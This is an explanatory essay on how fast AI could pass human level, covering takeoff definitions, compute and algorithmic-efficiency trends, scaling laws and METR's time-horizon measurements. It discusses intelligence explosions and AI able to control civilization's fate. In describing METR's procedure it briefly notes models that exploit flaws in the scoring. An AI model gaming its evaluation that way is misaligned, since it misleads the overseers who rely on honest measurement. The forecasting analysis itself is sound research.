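# Takeoff speed: how fast frontier AI models could reach and pass human level

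## What does takeoff speed mean, and what would count as fast?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated starting level, such as doing a fifth of all cognitive work, to a stated finishing level, such as surpassing experts at everything. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines the period as running from roughly "human-level" ability to a system that could control the fate of civilization. Other writers choose different start and end points, which explains much of the disagreement over fast and slow takeoff.

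The length of a takeoff matters because a speed-up in AI capabilities may outrun safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Bigger jumps between releases would leave less chance to learn from harm done by less capable systems. A rival a few months behind the leader would also be much further behind in ability.

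### Building and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random. The developer's computers go through an enormous amount of text, predicting each next fragment, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of predictions, the model can write, translate and program passably. The developer then sets it tasks, such as repairing a program until it works, and adjusts the parameters to make whatever succeeded more likely. The developer can run thousands of copies of the finished model at once, so one good model can amount to a large workforce.

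AI developers use computation, or "compute", in three main ways. Training compute goes into building a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often by training small models with one thing changed to see whether the change helps. Inference compute goes into running finished models, for customers or for the developer's own staff. These uses draw on the same chips, so a company that runs thousands of AI research agents has fewer chips left for the experiments those agents propose.

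Researchers also find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the compute needed for a given level of capability halves. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with three times the training compute and training methods four times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute, and should get roughly the model that twelve times the compute would have produced with the old methods.

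"A fixed level of capability" has to mean a level on some particular measure, because a new method might halve the compute needed for good programming while doing little for legal drafting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which revises a forecast discussed below, says that effective compute has no strict definition until someone picks a measure. It also expresses growing doubt that training compute is a single number that determines capability. Forecasters still use effective compute because they need a common unit for chips and ideas.

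More chips require factories and power stations, while better algorithms require researchers and experiments. If AI can do the researchers' part, it can use the algorithms it develops to improve itself.

### From Good's argument to the debate of 2008

The statistician I. J. Good described that feedback in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord notes that the argument relies on the process repeating, which Good left implicit: the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. This is usually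 called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for any contribution by AI to making better AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

Good's argument gives no timescale. It leaves open how much better each machine is than the last, how long each one takes to build, and whether the work needs anything besides intelligence, such as chips or months of testing. It also starts with a more capable machine than it needs to. A machine that surpassed people only at AI research could start the loop while still being very bad at much else.

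In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast takeoff would be in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use such tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a small group with a few big insights does not get far ahead of everyone else.

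Yudkowsky thought AI would differ because it could rewrite the system doing the improving, whereas people improve science and technology while their brains stay the same. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same exchange, he compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the interest is not reinvested, the payouts add up in a straight line, *y = mt*. If it is reinvested, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, so the total grows exponentially. With a chain of such feedbacks, Yudkowsky expected improvement either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM". He thought diminishing returns were unlikely to balance the feedbacks exactly enough to give a takeoff at a pace people find comfortable.

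Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that if an AI running on processors with two billion cycles a second undergoes an intelligence explosion at all, it would probably do so in fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations (about six days) or more than 10¹⁹ (about 160 years), because the range between is a narrow target. He called this a naive version of the story, and it is, since it counts only the time the AI spends thinking. One reader replied under *Hard Takeoff* that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, and that even afterwards it would depend on the human economy for parts. Another observed that *m* in the equation can take any value, so the equation has no dividing line between fast and slow. Both objections help show that the argument lacks an estimate of the rate.

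Hanson also expected much faster growth, guessing that the next great change in the economy would shorten its doubling time from about two decades to between a week and a month. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side of the argument, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

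### Four ways to set the clock

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by the calendar time between human-level AI and AI far beyond that level. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts objects that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Measuring a takeoff's length is of limited use when people disagree about when to start or stop counting.

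Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff would probably be slow, and proposed a test that doesn't require judging intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff could involve growth about six times today's rate. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings that came without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point in the six thousand years before that.

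Tom Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff as the time from when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it can perform 100%. A task counts once AI could do it, even if no employer has yet handed it over. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. To calculate the three years, the model assumes how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% one, then works out how long effective compute will take to grow by that much.

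The most detailed milestones come from a group of forecasters, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Two matter most here:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research and development. It writes all the code, and it matches the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The forecasters allow it 5% of the company's compute for the coding and 1% for the taste.
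- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the leading human specialists at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, but it must manage any tenth of them on half the country's AI compute.

The milestone beyond these is artificial superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The group admits that its step from research ability to general ability is very rough. But its milestones usefully separate AI that can speed up AI research from AI that can do everybody's job.

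### One path, four verdicts

In a hypothetical scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0. Progress is steady and unremarkable for most of six years. Three months before the end of year 6, a company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher. At the end of that year, a successor matches top experts at everything. For simplicity, this also counts as doing 100% of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence arrives six months later. Firms and governments have been slow to adopt AI. World output grows 3% a year through year 6, grows 25% in year 7, and doubles in year 8.

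| Yardstick | What it measures | Result on this path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human level to superintelligence | Six months | Moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | Output rises by just over a third in the four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
| Davidson | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Six years | Slow, at twice Davidson's estimate |
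| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Three months | Fast |

Neither Davidson's measure nor the AI Futures milestones has an official cut-off between fast and slow, so the last two verdicts are relative. Six years is long compared with Davidson's central estimate. Nine months from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence is at the fast end of the outcomes the AI Futures Project simulates.

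If the AI systems on that path stayed the same but businesses adopted them earlier, and world output grew 20% a year from year 2 to year 6, output would double in those four years and the takeoff would count as slow instead of fast by Christiano's test. Because the test reflects adoption as well as ability, it is useful for judging how much warning the economy will give, but less useful for tracking progress inside the laboratories.

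Even without slow adopters, the economic test can give a "fast" result when AI grows at a perfectly regular rate, with no breakthrough. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is small, its growth hardly shows in the total. Suppose it starts at a thousandth of the rest and grows tenfold a year, while the rest stands still. Total output goes from 100.1 to 101, then 110, then 200, then 1,100, so it doubles within a year without having doubled in the four years before. On this simple arithmetic, the result is "fast" if the AI part grows more than about threefold a year. Revenue at the leading AI companies was growing about 4.1-fold in 2025, according to figures from the research group Epoch used by the AI Futures Project. But revenue is a poor stand-in for AI's contribution to output, and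 no industry keeps up such a rate for long.

### Date, duration and smoothness

People who say they expect a slow takeoff sometimes mean that powerful AI is a long way off. That is a claim about when takeoff starts, which forecasters call "timelines". How long takeoff lasts is a separate question, and so is whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps.

Suppose capability rises steadily with training compute. If the first AI able to do serious research needs more compute than anyone can afford before 2045, and superintelligence needs only three times as much, takeoff would start late, could finish within a year or so, and would involve no jump. Alternatively, AI might soon be able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and learn the rest through a few sudden breakthroughs a decade apart. Takeoff would then be early, long and jumpy.

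When takeoff starts and how long it lasts may still be connected. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because some of the same assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, is not sure the connection is real, because a late start would come after huge amounts of compute had accumulated, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

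Smoothness causes more confusion, because "fast" and "slow" have also been used to describe it. Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group, labelled fast, with a continuous acceleration, labelled slow. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* objects to the second label by comparing a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Davidson's central path is gradual throughout, yet it goes from automating a fifth of cognitive work to superhuman AI in about four years. Whether the real path will have jumps is a dispute about how AI works, and calling a gradual takeoff slow does not help settle it.

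### Why human level is not one point

Every yardstick above except Christiano's relies somewhere on AI being as good as people, but that point is hard to identify because AI abilities are uneven. Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s but could only play chess. Frontier models are vastly broader, but they are still better at some skills than others. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The same update still places the full automation of coding in the future, whereas the original forecast had coding automated first and research taste catching up afterwards. The result does not overturn that order, because checkable tasks are probably easier and the bar for a Superhuman AI Researcher is the best researcher rather than an ordinary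 expert. But it does show that reaching human level in one skill is a poor guide to how close AI is in another.

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level can shift by decades depending only on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so the second date should be fairly close to the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no clear idea of what they were predicting.

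"Human level" also depends on which human the system is compared with and how much compute it uses. Matching the median professional is much easier than matching the best one. A system that equals a top researcher but uses a whole data centre to do it will not replace a research staff, which is why the AI Futures milestones include compute budgets.

This affects how we measure takeoff speed. If human level means matching people at every task, AI's strongest skills will be far ahead by the time its weakest catches up, and much of the progress to superintelligence will happen before Bostrom starts measuring. Davidson's count of tasks avoids choosing a single point for human level, but its end date depends heavily on the last few per cent of tasks. If AI went from 20% to 95% of cognitive tasks in two years and then needed ten more for the remainder, takeoff would last two years if the endpoint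 is "virtually all" tasks and twelve if it is all of them.

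## What has made frontier models improve so quickly?

Developers have improved frontier models by using more compute for training, finding methods that use it more efficiently, and selecting or generating better data. More recently, they have also trained models on problems with checkable answers and let trained models compute for longer before replying. Only the growth of training compute is easy to measure. Companies publish very little about their data or the later stages of training, so estimates of algorithmic efficiency include much of the effect of both.

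### Training compute and scaling laws

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Developers have used the money to run more chips for longer.

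Training runs account for only part of what AI companies spend on compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments.

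More training compute helps in a fairly predictable way. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as compute rises. A simple version is:

*L = E + aC*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text, and *C* is training compute. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants *a* and α are estimated from the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found an α of 0.093 for small models. With that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the avoidable error, and another tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to keep multiplying.

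A lower loss does not translate directly into abilities such as repairing a program. To relate compute to ability, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. The score rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. With unchanged methods, the paper's central estimate of that rise is about 0.39 points, or about 70% of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

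### Better data

Better training text lets a model learn more from the same amount of compute. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, adjust the mixture, and use existing models to write new text aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. It cites as evidence that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what the companies spend over time, so there is no growth rate to compare with the fivefold figure for compute.

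Some of the largest savings in compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, however, and distillation alone does not produce a model beyond the frontier. Differences between ordinary datasets are smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain.

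New training text is also running short. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a model that is better than they are.

### Learning from answers a computer can check

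Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gets around part of that shortage, because the model produces its own training material. Suppose a developer knows that the answer to a hard maths problem is 42. The model writes sixteen solutions, varying its approach at random. A program compares each final answer with 42 and finds that five match. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the working in those five more likely and the working in the other eleven less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model has picked up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, without anyone having to demonstrate them. For programming, the check is whether the code passes its tests.

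The method needs problems of the right difficulty, because if all sixteen attempts fail, the model has nothing to imitate. It also needs a quick, reliable way to check answers. Chan and colleagues contrast maths and coding with biology, where feedback may have to come from slow, noisy and expensive experiments. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change a training method, run a test and see whether the result improved.

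OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning models" in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The next section discusses how far to trust such indices. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, reasoning training improved early models' results on science and mathematics tests roughly as much as ten times the training compute would have. No one outside the companies can say how fast this stage of training is improving, because the companies publish too little about the compute it uses. Anthropic has given a figure of threefold a year, but described it as informal and did not explain it.

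### More computation at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and each line becomes part of the input for the next. This turns a problem that is too hard to solve in one step into a series of easier ones. An operator can also run several attempts at once and keep the best, or let the model work as an agent that tries something, checks the result and tries again. Each method uses extra inference compute to get a better answer from the same parameters.

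A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time it answers a question. Growth in use therefore depends on how many chips are available and how well they run finished models. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw compute supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier. Effective compute doesn't include these gains because it covers only training.

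### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers work out how much of the improvement in models the growth of compute explains, and attribute the remainder to better methods. Ho and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They gave every model a capability score, as described above.
2. They took three families of Meta's open models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Within a family the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so the differences in score show what compute does on its own. On average the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute.
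3. For each frontier model, they subtracted the part of its score that compute explained. The remainder rose by 0.297 points a year.
4. They converted that rise back into compute. A gain of 0.297 points is worth e^(0.297/0.168) times the compute, or about six times.

By this estimate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. The claim that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months comes from this estimate, and Chan and colleagues use it to project how fast automated research might go.

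The figure is much less certain than its decimal point suggests. The second step depends on just twelve models, four in each family. The estimate is fourfold a year from LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold from LLaMA 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, which would mean efficiency doubling about every two months.

Other methods do little to narrow the range of estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study that fitted a statistical model to published results, estimated a gain of about threefold a year for the main training run. According to a later critique, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower, because the model treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date. A cruder method compares the compute of two models with similar ability. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly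 and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply an absurd 5¹²-fold improvement a year. In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Measuring progress against a fixed target gives a lower number. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, which matters a good deal for this estimate.

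### A year's growth in effective compute

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 5 × 6 = 30-fold. If training compute then stops growing but efficiency still grows sixfold a year, effective compute also grows sixfold a year.

That is not a fall to a fifth of the old pace. Capability rises by a similar amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so the fair comparison is between logarithms. The logarithm of 6 is 53% of the logarithm of 30, so capability would keep rising at a little over half its former rate. The answer depends on which efficiency estimate is right:

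| Growth in efficiency per year | Effective compute, if training compute grows fivefold | Effective compute, if training compute stops growing | Share of the old pace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 3× | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 6× | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 10× | 59% |

All three rows are based on the assumption that, even without more compute, better methods would keep arriving and producing gains at the same rate. There is now experimental evidence against this.

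### Progress that pays off only at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this increase by rebuilding older methods and measuring how much worse they were. They expressed the difference as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to match an old one, the gain is 10×.

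Researchers began with a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a 2× difference. Together, all the tested improvements, including the move to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by 7.9× at this small scale, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

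Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Its loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so its disadvantage keeps widening. But a Transformer without the post-2017 refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

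If those lines are extended to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352× gain. Dividing compute better between model size and training text adds a further 3.7×. Until 2022, the standard advice favoured enlarging the model over giving it more text, and the resulting waste grew with the size of the run. With the smaller improvements, the total reaches 3,360×, within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate. The switch to Transformers and the better division of compute, whose gains both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms.

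This makes it hard to say what counts as software progress. If a developer froze its methods in 2023 and only trained larger models each year, its models would show efficiency gains of about 63% a year compared with an LSTM of the same ability, because the efficiency gap between the two designs widens with scale. They would show no gains compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM comparison would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer's methods had not changed.

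The exact figures are less certain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to about 10²², more than 100,000 times as many. They ran no experiments on data, and their study stops before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had also looked for changes in how methods scale and found the effect negligible. The newer work seems more convincing on that point because an experiment can hold either methods or budgets fixed. In historical records the two improved together, so a statistical fit has trouble separating their effects.

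Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what could follow, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. They also offer a less pessimistic reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of methods.

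In the 30-fold example, suppose half of the efficiency growth, measured in logarithms, depended on rising compute. If compute were then frozen, effective compute would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold, and capability would rise at about a quarter of its previous pace. If the share were 88%, effective compute would grow only 1.24-fold a year. A later section discusses what this means for runaway acceleration.

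### How long compute can keep growing

Part of the fivefold trend comes from longer training runs, and that part will end soon. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worth it, presumably because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. On trend, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth will become about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

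The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' demand for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The leaders could grow faster than the world's stock by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used some 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If a 20% share grew at those relative rates, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, the leaders could grow no faster than the industry. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

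Money is the harder limit. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Once the leaders have no more share to gain, fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were already on course for their combined investment to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue growth sustains this investment. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But Todd also notes that the price of compute rose about 30% in four months of early 2026, after years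 of falling by about that much annually, which suggests that demand had outgrown supply.

Power and construction look like less absolute limits, but both are slow to expand. A data centre drawing a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection from April 2025 that the leading system of mid-2030 would need nine gigawatts and cost $200 billion. Local opposition has also become an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

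An older Epoch AI study, summarized in The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be technically feasible by 2030. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in the first half of 2029. These estimates suggest that compute growth will slow noticeably towards the end of the decade, unless AI has made the economy grow much faster by then.

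Computing power would keep growing quickly for a while even if spending on chips stopped rising. Suppose spending levelled off just after a year in which the stock of chips had tripled in computing power, chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year per dollar, and old ones stayed in service. The stock would double in the next year, grow by about three-quarters the year after, and settle towards 1.5-fold growth a year. If training compute also grew 1.5-fold a year and efficiency still improved sixfold, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and capability would rise at about two-thirds of the pace in the 30-fold example. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that efficiency gains would slow too.

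## How fast are capabilities rising, and how well can that be measured?

More effective compute should produce better models, but measuring how much better requires testing them, and capability has no natural unit. Two measures dominate the debate. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) rates a model by how long skilled people need for the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On both measures, frontier models have improved roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as they did before.

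### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes with a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check.
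2. It pays specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. It connects the model to software that lets it run commands and edit files, then has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct the result.
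4. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
5. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has this form:

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The constant *k* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, which makes *k* about 0.56. On that curve the model has a 68% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 32% chance of completing a 48-hour one. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 11 seconds, so the headline figure depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a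 few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human timings come from people new to the task, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

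### A shorter doubling time

The original paper found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks:

| Models released | Doubling time with the original 170 tasks | Doubling time with the revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
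| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 196 days in the last column partly reflects their original scores. Doubling every 196 days means about 3.6-fold growth a year, while doubling every 89 days means about 17-fold. The estimates are imprecise because the revised trend is based on only 11 frontier models. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

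Some of the change comes from the revised tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the doubling time has shortened in recent years on both sets, so the choice of tasks does not explain the whole speed-up.

On the revised set, GPT-4 had a horizon of just under four minutes, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a little over five hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that followed.

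Growth looks less dramatic at the 80% horizon. Todd observes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% but on it, or slightly below, at 80%. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, but one reader thought the 80% figures looked like a one-off burst from reinforcement learning followed by a return to the old slope. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. If they are now diverging, either success declines more gradually with task length than it used to, or noise in the few longest tasks is inflating the 50% figure.

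### Running out of hard tasks

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task set. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those 31. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all the tasks.

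When a model fails few tasks, its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

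The 16-hour limit also makes it impossible to tell from this task set which trend continued through 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the horizon would pass the limit within a year on all three trends: it would reach about 19 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 37 hours if it doubled every 131, and 92 hours if it doubled every 89.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June with Claude Mythos 5. Testers tried the model on 38 of their hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its ability, though they judged the results consistent with improvement roughly on trend. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based that judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on one exercise modelled on a contest to train a small language model quickly.

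METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that it finds some abilities still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Longer tasks allow the tests to measure more capable models, but timing them takes a lot of specialist work. Each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a specialist a full working week, and one attempt gives a poor estimate of the typical time.

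### How much the errors matter

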